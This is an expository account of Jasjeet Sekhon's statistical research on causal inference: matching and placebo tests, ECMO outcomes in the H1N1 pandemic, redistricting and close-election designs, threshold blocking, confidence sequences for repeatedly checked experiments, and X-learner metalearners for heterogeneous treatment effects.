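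Diamond and Sekhon replied that weighting methods in general might be fragile in small samples when some people's estimated chance of treatment is close to zero or one. Hainmueller acknowledged a version of this problem. If few untreated people resemble the treated ones, those few get very large weights and the estimate depends heavily on them. But genetic matching has much the same weakness, because it can match one untreated person to many treated ones. The reply is therefore a reason to be cautious with either method when the groups barely overlap, but it doesn't count against entropy balancing's advantages in speed and precision.

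In 2020, Kallus complained more broadly that researchers had developed genetic matching and its rivals "ad hoc", with different ideas of what balance is. Diamond and Sekhon had already conceded much of this. They did not claim that their method was generally the best, and they called the measurement of balance an open question. GenMatch is also hard to scale because it repeats the matching thousands of times. Sävje, Higgins and Sekhon (2017) wrote that matching was practical only for fairly simple designs and moderately sized samples.

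### Exact matches and a wrong answer

No choice of weights, for covariates or people, can balance something nobody measured. In *Opiates for the Matches*, Sekhon told fellow political scientists that "selection on observables is a large concession, which should not be made lightly". He considered this assumption far more important than the choice of matching method. Matching and ordinary regression both depend on it, so switching from one to the other does not make a study's causal claim any safer.

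His main example was a dispute over phone calls urging people to vote. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, Alan Gerber and Donald Green found that short nonpartisan calls did not raise turnout. Kosuke Imai argued in 2005 that the randomisation had failed, because the groups differed by more than chance would explain. He used propensity score matching and found that the calls worked. Imai's criticism led Gerber and Green to find and correct several data errors. But they had randomised households, not individuals, and the corrected groups were balanced when analysts compared households.

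Sekhon used placebo tests, which apply a method where the true effect must be zero, to check whether matching could be trusted here. The campaign had planned to call some people but never reached them, so the calls could not have affected their turnout. Matching nevertheless produced an estimated decrease in turnout of 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.3.

The second test used larger experiments in Michigan and Iowa. Matching estimated that a phone call had raised turnout by 1.61 points in an election held before the call, which is impossible. The estimate was more than six standard errors from zero. The matches were exact on age, gender, household size, the competitiveness of the election and voting in the election before that. The estimate was wrong even though these covariates were perfectly balanced, perhaps because people who answer the phone are also more likely to vote.

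Sekhon concluded that researchers should presume selection on observables to be false unless they have compelling evidence for it, and should give less credit to studies that lack placebo tests. Passing such a test would not prove the assumption, since a method can be right about one outcome and wrong about another. He thought that only randomised designs could be "mass produced" with much success. He also cited the example of doctors who had prescribed hormone replacement therapy based on observational studies. He said that tens of thousands of women probably died as a result.

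### Artificial lungs in the flu pandemic

Sekhon nonetheless applied matching to medicine for years, often with the health economist Richard Grieve. In 2008 they studied how health programmes pay providers, and in 2013 they studied types of hip replacement. One early project was on pulmonary artery catheters, tubes that doctors thread through the heart to monitor very ill patients. Using genetic matching on observational data, they reproduced the main findings of an existing randomised trial, which earlier analyses had not done.

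Sekhon also co-authored a 2011 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, led by Moronke Noah and Giles Peek, which had no such trial to check its results against. The study examined extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and returns it while the lungs recover. ECMO's value for adults was disputed, and it doubled hospital costs compared with conventional care, according to Infection Control Today.

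During the H1N1 flu pandemic in the winter of 2009–10, four British centres accepted 80 patients with failing lungs for ECMO. Of the 80, 69 received it and 22 died (Medical Xpress, 2011). Noah and colleagues looked for comparable patients among 1,756 people in a study of critical care patients with suspected or confirmed H1N1. They used three matching methods, each based on demographic details, physical measurements and other illnesses.

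| Matching method | Pairs | Died, referred for ECMO | Died, not referred | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual matching | 59 | 23.7% | 52.5% | 0.45 (0.26 to 0.79) |
| Propensity score | 75 | 24.0% | 46.7% | 0.51 (0.31 to 0.81) |
| GenMatch | 75 | 24.0% | 50.7% | 0.47 (0.31 to 0.72) |

Referral was associated with about half the risk of death under every method. In the GenMatch comparison, 18 of the 75 referred patients died, compared with 38 of their matches. The result also held when the researchers changed which patients they included.

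The matching left out some of the worst cases. Of the 80 referred patients, 22 died, but the GenMatch pairs included only 75 of those patients and 18 of the deaths, so four of the five unmatched patients must have died. Including all five raises the death rate among referred patients to 27.5%, still far below the rate among their matches.

The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of them used the same records and would share any error caused by missing information. Patients counted as referred only if a centre accepted them and they survived the transfer. If specialists favoured patients with better prospects for reasons not in the data, part of the apparent benefit would come from that selection. A French study of H1N1 patients from 2009 to 2011 also casts doubt on the benefit. It matched 52 of 103 patients who had received ECMO early with similar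 patients who had not, and found no difference in mortality.

### Trials, routine data and cancer drugs

Randomised trials have a weakness too, because the people who take part may differ from the patients doctors later treat. In the hospital example, the drug raised scores by an average of 20 points for severe patients and 10 for mild ones. A trial in which a fifth of the patients were severe would find an average effect of 12 points, but the average effect in a hospital where half were severe would be 15.

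Sekhon addressed this in a 2015 paper with Erin Hartman, Grieve and Roland Ramsahai in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*. They estimated the treatment effect from a trial, using observational data to adjust the mix of trial patients to resemble the people who receive the treatment in practice. The method includes a placebo test that checks whether, after the adjustment, treated patients in the trial do as well on average as treated patients outside it. If they don't, the two groups still differ in some way that affects outcomes. The paper again used the pulmonary artery catheter as its example.

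In 2016 Grieve, Sekhon and others applied the argument to health policy in a *British Medical Journal* article, listed on Sekhon's CV as "Reliance on 'Real World' Data Threatens Patient Outcomes". England's Cancer Drugs Fund paid for cancer drugs that the National Health Service did not routinely provide. Under reforms that year, it could fund a promising drug for a limited time while hospitals collected data on the patients who took it. Sekhon and his co-authors argued that such data were a poor substitute for randomised trials. Confounding is the obvious danger, because patients who get a new cancer drug may be fitter than those who don't.

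## Testing natural experiments and close elections, 2009 to 2017

Matching can balance only recorded characteristics, so political scientists became increasingly interested in natural experiments, such as the comparison of absentee and election-day ballots in Palm Beach County. New district maps and near-tied elections seemed to provide something close to random assignment, which would balance unmeasured characteristics too. Sekhon spent much of the period from 2009 to 2017 checking whether popular designs of this kind work as claimed.

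### The wrong comparison group

In *When Natural Experiments Are Neither Natural nor Experiments* (2012), Sekhon and Rocío Titiunik, a political scientist then at Michigan, described a problem with how researchers choose the groups they compare. Researchers running a trial define the groups before randomising, but in a natural experiment they choose them afterwards and may choose two that randomisation would not have made comparable. This problem is less obvious than the possibility that the event was not random, which most researchers know about. To isolate it, Sekhon and Titiunik assumed that the event was random and asked which comparison that would justify.

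Their main example was the personal vote, the extra support incumbents get because voters know them. In 2000 Stephen Ansolabehere and two co-authors had proposed measuring it with redistricting. After district lines change, most incumbents face some voters they already represented and some who are new. Both groups see the same challenger and campaign, so any difference in their support for the incumbent seems to come from familiarity.

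Suppose a lottery moves some voters from district A to district B just before an election:

| Voters | District before | District after | Took part in the lottery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in A | A | A | Yes |
| Moved | A | B | Yes |
| Always in B | B | B | No |

The 2000 design compares the moved voters with those who were always in B, but the lottery only made the moved voters similar to those left in A. If personal votes didn't exist, and B's Republican incumbent appealed to 60% of B's original voters and 45% of A's, the incumbent would get 45% among the moved voters and the comparison would still show a personal vote of 15 points. Adjusting for past votes could shrink the error, but the estimate would then depend on selection on observables, not on the lottery.

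The lottery does justify comparing moved voters with those left in A, but this comparison is also flawed because the two groups have different incumbents, challengers and campaigns after the change. With a single redistricting, no two groups have both the same history and the same election afterward.

### Two maps in Texas

Sekhon and Titiunik's solution needs two redistrictings in a row, which Texas had in 2002 and 2004. (An early version of the paper was called "Exploiting Tom DeLay", after the Republican congressman who had pushed for the second map.) It compares voters who moved to the same district at different times:

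| Voters | 2000 | 2002 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved early | A | B | B |
| Moved late | A | A | B |

In 2004 both groups face the same candidates. The groups shared a district until 2000, so the main difference is that the early movers have had B's incumbent for one more term. The design still depends on the assumption that, without redistricting, the two groups' support for incumbents would have followed the same trend.

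In both Texas and California, areas where the incumbent had done badly were more likely to be moved, so the real maps were not random. Sekhon and Titiunik used genetic matching on ten measures of past votes, turnout and registration to account for this. Before matching, areas that were about to move differed from the others by 15.9 points in their Democratic House vote in 2000. Matching cut the difference to 0.7 points. As a placebo test, they estimated the second map's effect on the 2002 election, which took place before that map existed. The estimate was 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 1.0.

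The table shows how many percentage points more the incumbent received from voters who had been in the district longer. California had only one new map, so its figures come from the weaker comparison with voters who were always in B.

| State | Election | Moved to an incumbent of the same party | Moved to an incumbent of the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2004 | 0.6 (−0.4 to 1.8) | 11.9 (6.0 to 19.1) |
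| Texas | 2006 | 0.8 (−0.9 to 2.6) | 3.9 (1.0 to 6.9) |
| California | 2002 | 2.2 (1.7 to 2.7) | 10.3 (9.3 to 11.2) |
| California | 2004 | 2.4 (2.0 to 2.8) | 10.2 (9.3 to 11.1) |
| California | 2006 | −0.7 (−1.3 to −0.2) | 3.1 (1.9 to 4.3) |

In Texas, an extra term with an incumbent of the same party made almost no difference. The difference was large only when voters' new incumbent belonged to a different party from their previous one, and that estimate comes from just 70 small areas.

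An older regression method compares seats where the incumbent is running with seats where the incumbent has retired. Caughey and Sekhon (2011) report in *Elections and the Regression Discontinuity Design* that this method gives an incumbency advantage of about 9 points for 1942 to 2008. But that figure also includes the effects of incumbents scaring off strong challengers and tending to be better candidates. The 2000 redistricting design is closer to the Texas one, though it measures familiarity built up over an unspecified number of terms instead of exactly one.

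Sekhon and Titiunik warned against attributing any difference between their estimates and earlier redistricting estimates to their design, because the years, places and units of analysis also differed. When they applied the comparison they had criticised to same-party moves in Texas, with similar adjustments, it gave 0.2 points for 2004. Their logical objection is sound, but the Texas data do not show that the wrong comparison group produced a wrong answer.

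### A real lottery in Mumbai

A comparison based on a real lottery can still be open to doubt. Before each city election, Mumbai reserved about a third of its wards at random for female candidates. Rikhil Bhavnani studied whether the 1997 quotas still helped women in 2002, using only wards that were open to men in 2002. Of these wards, women won 21.6% of those that had been reserved in 1997 and 3.7% of the others.

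Sekhon and Titiunik pointed out that the 2002 lottery could distort this result. Parties may treat open wards as men's seats when other wards are reserved for women, and new candidates may be easier to discourage than women who already hold office. Wards that were open both times would then have unusually few women, even if the earlier quota had not improved women's chances.

When Sekhon and Titiunik included every ward, the gap fell from 17.9 points to 13.4 and was no longer statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the original finding, because the law guaranteed that women would win the added wards, and including those wards shrinks the gap and adds noise.

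Their other check provides stronger evidence. About 30% of the wards open in 1997 had been reserved for women in 1992. If those quotas had worked as well as the 1997 ones seemed to, women should have won about 9% of the open wards in 1997, but they won 3.4%. This check isn't conclusive either, because the 1992 quotas may not have been assigned at random and the ward boundaries later changed.

### Near-tied elections as coin flips

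Regression discontinuity compares units just above and just below a cut-off. The first study to use it, in 1960, examined a scholarship for students who scored above a threshold on a test. If students' later results jump at the threshold, the scholarship is the likely cause. With X for the score, c for the cut-off and Y for the outcome, the estimated effect is

lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

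The first term is the average outcome as scores approach the cut-off from above, and the second is the average as they approach it from below. The difference equals the treatment's effect at the cut-off if the average potential outcomes do not jump there.

In 2008 the economist David Lee applied this design to the US House of Representatives, where the cut-off is half the two-party vote. Lee argued that chance events such as bad weather prevent candidates from controlling their exact vote share, so the winner of a near-tie is effectively chosen at random. He estimated that winning a seat raised a party's vote share at the next election by more than 7 percentage points and its chance of winning that election by 35 points. More than 20 studies soon used close elections in the same way.

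Caughey and Sekhon rebuilt the House data for 1942 to 2008, correcting many errors and adding dozens of characteristics of districts and candidates. They focused on races with a margin below half a percentage point, or a vote share between 49.75% and 50.25% in a two-candidate race. Democrats won 43 of these 85 races.

If these races were coin flips, the seats Democrats narrowly won and those they narrowly lost should have been equally likely to be Democratic already. Any difference should shrink as the margin does, but it grew:

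| Margin below | Races | Already Democratic, among narrow losses | Already Democratic, among narrow wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 320 | 38% | 50% |
| 1 point | 167 | 27% | 55% |
| 0.5 points | 85 | 19% | 58% |
| 0.25 points | 45 | 18% | 54% |

The party that held the seat won 59 of the 85 closest races. Candidates with much more political experience than their opponents won 70% of the time. By October, *Congressional Quarterly*, a politics magazine, had picked a favourite in 44 of the races, and 31 of those favourites won. Even in races it had called toss-ups, two-thirds of the winners had outspent their opponents. The districts' demographics and usual presidential vote were at most modestly related to who won.

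In a message that Gelman posted online in *Regression discontinuity designs* (2011), Sekhon wrote that "close House elections are anything but random." Jason Snyder had noted incumbents' success in these races in an unpublished 2005 paper, but most researchers had missed it. Lee had fitted a smooth curve to elections of every margin, which a sudden change in a few dozen races barely affects. Tests also showed no advantage to either party, because each did equally well in its own seats.

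The imbalance could bias Lee's estimate in either direction. Narrow Democratic wins mostly came in bad years for Democrats, so the party's vote would probably have recovered at the next election anyway, which would make winning look more valuable than it is. But about 20% of the incumbents who barely won then retired, while none of the challengers who barely won did, which would make winning look less valuable than it is.

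Caughey and Sekhon calculated that a hidden factor would have to multiply the odds of winning by at least 2.4 to make the result statistically insignificant. That is a large effect, but Democrats' odds of winning these 85 races were nearly six times as high in seats they already held. Matching could not fix the problem because too few narrow winners had comparable narrow losers.

### Fraud, recounts or election day

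Caughey and Sekhon examined how one side could win so many very close races. They drew a random sample of 75 races decided by less than 0.75 percentage points and reconstructed each from news reports.

They found few credible cases of organised fraud. Historians also think fraud declined over the period, while the incumbent party's advantage did not. Recounts in 35 of the races changed the winner in three. All three reversals favoured the incumbent, but they were too few to explain the overall pattern.

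The remaining explanation was activity on or before election day. Well-funded campaigns follow turnout closely and can respond by driving supporters to the polls or asking a judge to extend voting hours. Caughey and Sekhon thought this was the most likely explanation but did not claim to have settled the question.

They did not reject regression discontinuity, arguing that it still needed weaker assumptions than the older regression method and that its assumptions could at least be checked. They also suggested that races for less professionalised bodies, such as state legislatures, might be closer to random.

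### Forty thousand other races

The main reply, published in 2015 by Eggers, Folke and colleagues, tested how far the problem extended. Their 2013 manuscript, *On The Validity Of The Regression Discontinuity Design For Estimating Electoral Effects*, included more than 40,000 races decided by less than 10 points, 4,212 of them by less than one point. Its 20 data sets, some of which overlap, covered ten countries and elections ranging from national parliaments to mayors in Mexico and Bavaria.

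As a placebo test, they measured whether winning an election appeared to affect who had won the previous one. The postwar House failed this test under most versions of the analysis. None of the other data sets, which included the House from 1880 to 1944 and American state legislatures, showed a consistent advantage for the incumbent party. Some were too small to rule one out, such as New Zealand's, which had 27 races within one point. Others were larger, with 1,047 such races for English-style local councils in Britain and 582 for American state legislatures.

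Eggers and colleagues also reanalysed Caughey and Sekhon's data. Once they accounted for which party held the seat, the differences in money, experience and expert ratings were no longer statistically significant. Those differences are therefore not evidence of a problem beyond the incumbent party's success, which still needs explaining.

They doubted that campaign effort could explain a pattern confined to so narrow a range, because campaigns would have to predict their vote share to within about a quarter of a point. In 2012, campaign workers' forecasts were off by 8 points on average, and the final polls in close House races by about 2. These figures are weaker evidence against the idea that campaigns react during election day, though a campaign watching turnout would still need a very precise estimate.

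Eggers and colleagues concluded that the House result was probably due to chance. In 20 independent settings with no real problem, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%, and of at least one below 0.01 is 18%. But this argument depends on the choice of test. The p-values for the postwar House ranged from 0.07 to below 0.001, and the probability of at least one p-value below 0.001 in 20 such settings is about 2%.

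The anomaly in the postwar House data therefore still has no convincing explanation. Researchers who study those elections have to deal with it, but it is not a good reason to distrust studies of close elections elsewhere. Eggers and colleagues agreed with Caughey and Sekhon that researchers must justify the design for each setting, and that even in the House it may be better than the alternatives.

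### Is a cut-off a small experiment?

Sekhon and Titiunik then questioned the coin-flip comparison itself. In *On Interpreting the Regression Discontinuity Design as a Local Experiment* (2017), they used the example of a school that gives extra algebra lessons to students who score 50 or less on an exam. Suppose each student would normally get the same score on the next exam, and the lessons add 5 points.

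Among students within 5 points of the cut-off, assuming their scores are evenly spread, those who got the lessons averaged 47.5 on the first exam and 52.5 on the second, while the others averaged 52.5 on both. Comparing the second-exam averages makes the lessons appear useless, because the two groups differed in ability from the start. Fitting a line to each side gives the right answer, a gain of 5 points, since the lines reach 55 and 50 at a score of 50. Regression discontinuity works here even though the assignment isn't random at all, but analysing the students as if they were in an experiment fails.

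Randomising the scores would not fully solve this. If the school replaced every score between 45 and 55 with a random number from that range, students on either side of 50 would be equally able on average. But if a higher mark encouraged students to work harder, the mark itself would affect the next exam, and the comparison would mix that encouragement with the effect of the lessons. An ordinary trial avoids this problem because the random number only assigns the treatment.

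Sekhon and Titiunik (2016), in *Understanding Regression Discontinuity Designs As Observational Studies*, concluded that the design's credibility "ranks decidedly below that of actual experiments", though they considered it among the best methods available without an experiment. Researchers know the rule that assigns treatment based on a score, but not what produced the score. Balance tests are also less useful than in a trial, because covariates can be smooth at the cut-off while the potential outcomes jump, or the other way round.

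Titiunik (2020) later extended the argument to natural experiments in general, saying that they differ from randomised experiments in kind, not just in degree.

### David Freedman

Sekhon's caution about statistical models had a precedent at Berkeley. David Freedman, a statistician there who died in 2008, argued that social scientists too often relied on regression models whose assumptions they had not checked. In his 1991 essay "Statistical Models and Shoe Leather", he held up John Snow's work on cholera in Victorian London as a better example. Snow went from house to house to find out which company supplied the water where people had died. Caughey and Sekhon's work on the House was somewhat similar, since it depended on correcting old records and reading news reports about individual races.

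Sekhon, David Collier and Philip Stark edited a collection of Freedman's papers, *Statistical Models and Causal Inference*, which Cambridge University Press published in 2010. That year *Political Analysis* published an article by Freedman and Sekhon on probit models, which researchers use for yes-or-no outcomes such as whether someone votes. In it, they warned against a standard two-step correction for unmeasured differences between treated and untreated people. They preferred to estimate the whole model at once, but found that common software often failed to do so reliably, even with a few covariates.

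## Large experiments and machine learning for treatment effects, 2013 to 2023

Most of the studies described so far estimated a single number, such as the average effect of an extra term in office. An average can hide large differences between people. In the hospital example, the drug helped severely ill patients twice as much as mildly ill ones, which would matter to a hospital short of the drug. From about 2013, Sekhon worked increasingly on who benefits from a treatment, and on experiments with thousands or millions of participants.

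In *Improving Massive Experiments with Threshold Blocking*, presented at a colloquium on causal inference and big data, Sekhon (2015) listed some of the difficulties. Researchers wanted to know about ever smaller subgroups, and some traditional designs took too long to compute for very large experiments. Researchers also had more freedom in how they analysed their data, and false positives had become much more common.

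### Blocking an experiment with millions of people

Small chance differences between two randomly assigned groups of a million people can still obscure the effect of an online advert, because the advert may change behaviour very little and a few customers may spend far more than the rest. In *Improving massive experiments with threshold blocking*, Higgins, Sävje and Sekhon (2016) cited a 15-million-person experiment on voting whose results were significant only after adjustment for covariates.

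Blocking reduces chance differences before the experiment starts. Researchers sort people into small groups with similar covariates, then randomise within each group. In the hospital example, they would treat two of the four severe patients and two of the four mild ones. Across the 36 draws that do this, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 4 points, compared with nearly 14 across all 70 possible draws.

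The hard part is finding good groups when there are many covariates. There are 654,729,075 ways to divide 20 people into pairs, and about 5.2 trillion ways to divide them into groups of two or more. Threshold blocking requires only a minimum group size, k, and finds a good arrangement quickly:

1. Link each person to the k − 1 people most similar to them.
2. Choose some people as seeds, with no two seeds within two links of each other, until nobody else qualifies.
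3. Form a block from each seed and everyone directly linked to it.
4. Add each remaining person to a block that contains someone they are linked to.

Suppose λ is the largest difference between two people in the same block under the best possible arrangement. Higgins and colleagues proved that no link in step 1 is longer than λ. Everyone is at most two links from their block's seed, so two people in the same block are at most four links apart and differ by at most 4λ.

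In simulations with two covariates, the basic program grouped 100 million people within 11 minutes. The three methods that Higgins and colleagues compared it with took between 20 minutes and two hours for 20,000 people, and needed more than 48 gigabytes of memory for samples above 50,000. With 10,000 people, the typical error was about 21 times as large without blocking as with it. Higgins and colleagues acknowledged that this figure exaggerates the benefit, because the two covariates almost entirely determined the outcome. When covariates don't help predict the outcome, threshold blocking does worse than blocking with fixed group sizes, according to *The performance and efficiency of Threshold Blocking* (2015).

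Researchers can also adjust for such groups after the experiment. This approach, known as post-stratification, is nearly as precise as blocking. Sekhon, Luke Miratrix and Bin Yu studied it in a 2013 paper. In his talk, Sekhon said the main benefit of blocking is transparency. Researchers choose the important covariates before they see any outcomes, so they have less room to search for an adjustment that gives the result they want.

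### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

Another way to get a false positive is to check an experiment too often. Suppose an online shop tests a new checkout page that in fact changes nothing. If the shop calculates an ordinary 95% confidence interval once, at a sample size it chose in advance, the interval will wrongly exclude zero 5% of the time. But results arrive by the minute, and the staff may stop the test as soon as the interval excludes zero. If equal numbers of customers arrive between looks, the risk grows like this:

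| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |

Ten separate experiments would give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Ten looks at the same experiment give less than half that chance, because each look reuses the earlier data, but the chance keeps rising with more looks. By a theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest errors in a running average, measured in standard errors, grow roughly as √(2 ln ln t) after t observations. This growth is extremely slow but has no limit, so a shop that never stopped looking would be certain to see the error cross any fixed threshold, including the 1.96 standard errors of an ordinary 95% interval, and raise a false alarm.

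### An interval that holds at every look

A confidence sequence solves this problem by giving a new interval after every observation, each somewhat wider than an ordinary confidence interval. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced the idea in 1967. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, made the intervals narrower and extended them to many more kinds of data. Sekhon was one of the paper's four authors, and the *Annals of Statistics* published it in 2021.

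Let θ be the true value, CI(t) the interval after t observations and α the permitted error rate, which is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The two guarantees are:

- Ordinary interval: for every t, P(θ is in CI(t)) ≥ 1 − α
- Confidence sequence: P(for every t, θ is in CI(t)) ≥ 1 − α

*Confidence Horizons* (2026), a more recent paper, points out that the only difference is that "for every t" has moved inside the probability. If 1,000 shops each tested a useless page indefinitely, on average at least 950 of them would never see a false alarm. The shops could stop a test at any time and for any reason, or extend it after a disappointing result.

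The proof resembles an argument about gambling. It assumes that the measurements' random variation is no more extreme than that of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. S(t) is the sum of the first t measurements minus t times their true mean. For any positive number λ, exp(λS(t) − λ²t/2) behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and has no advantage over the house, because its expected value never rises. Such a gambler has at most a 1-in-40 chance of ever reaching $40. If the chance were higher, the gambler could plan to stop at $40 and expect to leave with more than $1.

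It follows that S(t) stays below ln(40)/λ + λt/2 at every t with a probability of at least 97.5%. With a second bound for errors in the other direction, the probability that both hold is at least 95%. But the limit grows linearly with t, so dividing it by t gives a bound on the error in the average that never falls below λ/2, however much data arrives.

Howard and colleagues therefore joined many lines together. They divided time into periods, each twice as long as the one before, and used a line suited to each period. The periods share the permitted error. In one version the first gets 32% of it, the second 12% and the third 7%, and the shares of all the infinitely many periods add up to 100%. After smoothing, the interval around the average of the first t measurements is

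average ± 1.7 √{[ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)] / t}

This formula works as it stands for measurements between −1 and 1. If every measurement is between 0 and 1, as when a customer either buys or doesn't, the interval is half as wide.

### What the guarantee costs

The table compares this formula with an ordinary 95% interval for data with a standard deviation of 1.

| Observations | Ordinary interval | Confidence sequence | Ratio of widths |
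|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 0.196 | ± 0.399 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | ± 0.062 | ± 0.130 | 2.10 |
| 10,000 | ± 0.0196 | ± 0.0421 | 2.15 |
| 100,000 | ± 0.0062 | ± 0.0135 | 2.18 |

Doubling the width is expensive. To match the precision of an ordinary interval with 10,000 observations, the confidence sequence needs about 47,000.

Howard and colleagues recommended the formula only when simplicity is essential. They preferred a version that averages over many values of λ and can be tuned to a planned sample size. At that size, its interval is about 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary one, so it needs about 2.4 times as much data for the same precision. With 100 times the planned amount of data, the ratio of widths rises only to about 1.8. A shop may avoid collecting some of the extra data by stopping early when an effect is large.

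To apply the method to an experiment, the shop can give each customer a score whose expected value is the effect on that customer. Suppose a coin flip decides which page each customer sees. A customer who sees the new page and buys scores +2, one who sees the old page and buys scores −2, and everyone else scores 0. Someone who would buy in either case is equally likely to score +2 or −2, which averages to the effect of 0. Someone who would buy only with the new page is equally likely to score +2 or 0, which averages to the effect of 1. The shop can narrow the interval by predicting each customer's behaviour in advance and scoring only the difference from the prediction. Bad predictions widen the interval but do not invalidate it.

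Between 100 and 100,000 observations in a simulated experiment with an average effect of about 10 percentage points, the confidence sequence was about twice as wide as the ordinary interval. The ordinary interval missed the true effect at many points in that range. The method estimates the average effect on the customers so far, so it doesn't require weekday customers to resemble weekend ones.

Howard and colleagues also tested a shortcut, similar to a method used on a commercial testing platform, that puts an estimated variance into a formula that assumes the variance is known. When only 1% of outcomes were successes, as with a rare purchase, the shortcut gave too many false alarms. Their method controlled the error rate, and its intervals were only slightly wider than the shortcut's in large samples.

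The method requires outcomes with known limits, which purchases have but spending may not. Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2024) relaxed the assumptions in *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences*, but their guarantee holds only approximately, in large samples. A team willing to plan a fixed schedule of checks can get narrower intervals from older methods common in clinical trials. Confidence sequences are most useful when nobody knows in advance how often people will look at the results or when they will stop the experiment.

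### Three ways to estimate who benefits

To find out who benefits, researchers estimate the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), the average effect among people with the same covariates. In symbols,

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

In the hospital example, τ is 20 for severe illness and 10 for mild illness. Researchers cannot estimate effects on individuals, even with unlimited data. Suppose half of all patients score +1 and half score −1, with or without a drug. The drug may do nothing, or it may switch every patient's score from +1 to −1 or from −1 to +1. The data would look the same in both cases, but the CATE is also zero in both, so researchers can still estimate it.

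Machine-learning programs are good at predicting outcomes from covariates, but researchers can't train them directly on treatment effects, because each person's record shows only one of the two potential outcomes. A metalearner instead estimates the effects by dividing the problem into ordinary prediction tasks. In *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (2019), Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues compared two existing metalearners with a new one, the X-learner.

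The S-learner (for "single") trains one model, μ̂(x, w), on everyone, with treatment w as one more input. It estimates the effect as μ̂(x, 1) − μ̂(x, 0), the change in the prediction when treatment switches from no to yes. The method can fail when other inputs predict the outcome much better than treatment does, because the model may then leave treatment out and the estimated effect will be zero.

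The T-learner (for "two") trains one model, μ̂₁, on treated people and another, μ̂₀, on untreated people, then estimates the treatment effect as μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x). The estimate always uses treatment status, but because the models are fitted separately, differences between their errors can look like treatment effects.

The X-learner has three steps:

1. Train μ̂₁ and μ̂₀, as in the T-learner.
2. Fill in each person's missing outcome with a prediction from the other group's model. The estimated effect for treated person i is Yᵢ − μ̂₀(Xᵢ), and for untreated person i it is μ̂₁(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ. Then train two more models that predict these effects from the covariates, τ̂₁ on the treated people and τ̂₀ on the untreated people.
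3. Combine the two models: τ̂(x) = g(x)τ̂₀(x) + [1 − g(x)]τ̂₁(x), where g(x) is a weight between 0 and 1, usually the estimated propensity score.

If few people receive the treatment, g is close to zero and the final estimate depends almost entirely on τ̂₁. That model uses missing outcomes predicted by μ̂₀, which is fitted to data from the many untreated people.

### Four customers and a promotional email

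Suppose a shop has 4,000 customers, 1,000 each with one, two, three and four past orders. It sends a promotional email to one randomly chosen customer in each group, and the email raises spending by $5 in every group. Without the email, customers with one or two past orders spend $10 on average, and those with three or four spend $30. An analyst can see this jump clearly in the data on the 3,996 customers who got no email. The four who got it are too few to show the jump, so a cautious analyst fits a straight line to their spending.

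| Past orders | Average without email | Spending of emailed customer | Line through emailed customers | T-learner | Effect from step 2 | X-learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $16 | $13.60 | $3.60 | $6 | $5.60 |
| 2 | $10 | $14 | $21.20 | $11.20 | $4 | $5.20 |
| 3 | $30 | $36 | $28.80 | −$1.20 | $6 | $4.80 |
| 4 | $30 | $34 | $36.40 | $6.40 | $4 | $4.40 |

The T-learner subtracts a jump from a straight line, so its estimates range from −$1.20 to $11.20. The X-learner first subtracts the well-measured average from each emailed customer's spending, which removes the jump, and then fits a line to the differences. With g equal to 0.001, the model trained on the other customers barely affects the result. An S-learner might leave the email out of its model, since only four of the 4,000 records are for emailed customers.

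This example suits the X-learner because the effect is simpler than the spending pattern. If the effect jumped between levels, four customers would be too few for any method. Künzel and colleagues thought that effects are often simpler than outcomes in real data, and proved that the X-learner benefits when they are. If the effect is a linear function of the covariates and there are enough untreated people, the X-learner's average squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of treated people. The T-learner's error may fall only as fast as n^(−2/3), even with a single covariate. Ten times as many treated people would cut the error by a factor of 10 for the X-learner but only 4.6 for the T-learner. Künzel and colleagues believed that the advantage extends well beyond linear effects but could not prove it in general.

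### When the X-learner loses

Künzel and colleagues tested the metalearners in six simulations, using both random forests, which average many large decision trees, and Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which add up many small ones.

| Simulations | Share treated | True effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Simple: 8 for some people and 0 for others | X-learner much the best |
| 2 and 3 | 50% | As complex as the outcomes | T-learner especially good, though the X-learner often matched or beat it |
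| 4 to 6 | 50%, or dependent on a covariate | Zero for everyone | S-learner usually best and X-learner second |

The S-learner tends to estimate effects close to zero, which helps when the true effect is zero. The T-learner does well when outcomes with and without treatment have nothing in common, because data from one group then can't improve the model for the other. The X-learner was never the worst of the three. As a rule of thumb, Künzel and colleagues recommended the X-learner unless researchers have good reason to think that the effect is mostly zero. They recommended using it with BART for small data sets and random forests for large ones.

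The results also depended on the prediction method and its settings. Another test tried 1,000 different settings for each metalearner. The X-learner could match the S-learner when the treatment had no effect, or the T-learner when the effect was complex, but no single setting was best for both. Because the true effects are unknown in real data, researchers cannot easily tell which setting to use.

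### Voters and door-to-door conversations

The first real application used an experiment by Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer. Before Michigan's August 2006 primary, they assigned 38,218 registered voters to receive a letter listing their own and their neighbours' voting records and promising an updated chart after the election. Turnout in this group was 8.1 percentage points higher than among the 191,243 people assigned to get no letter.

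The X-learner's estimates were largest for people who had voted in three or four of five earlier elections, and much smaller for those who had voted in none or all of them. A campaign with a limited number of letters could therefore target people who vote sometimes. For a few people who had voted only once, the estimated effect was negative, which fits reports that some recipients complained to election officials.

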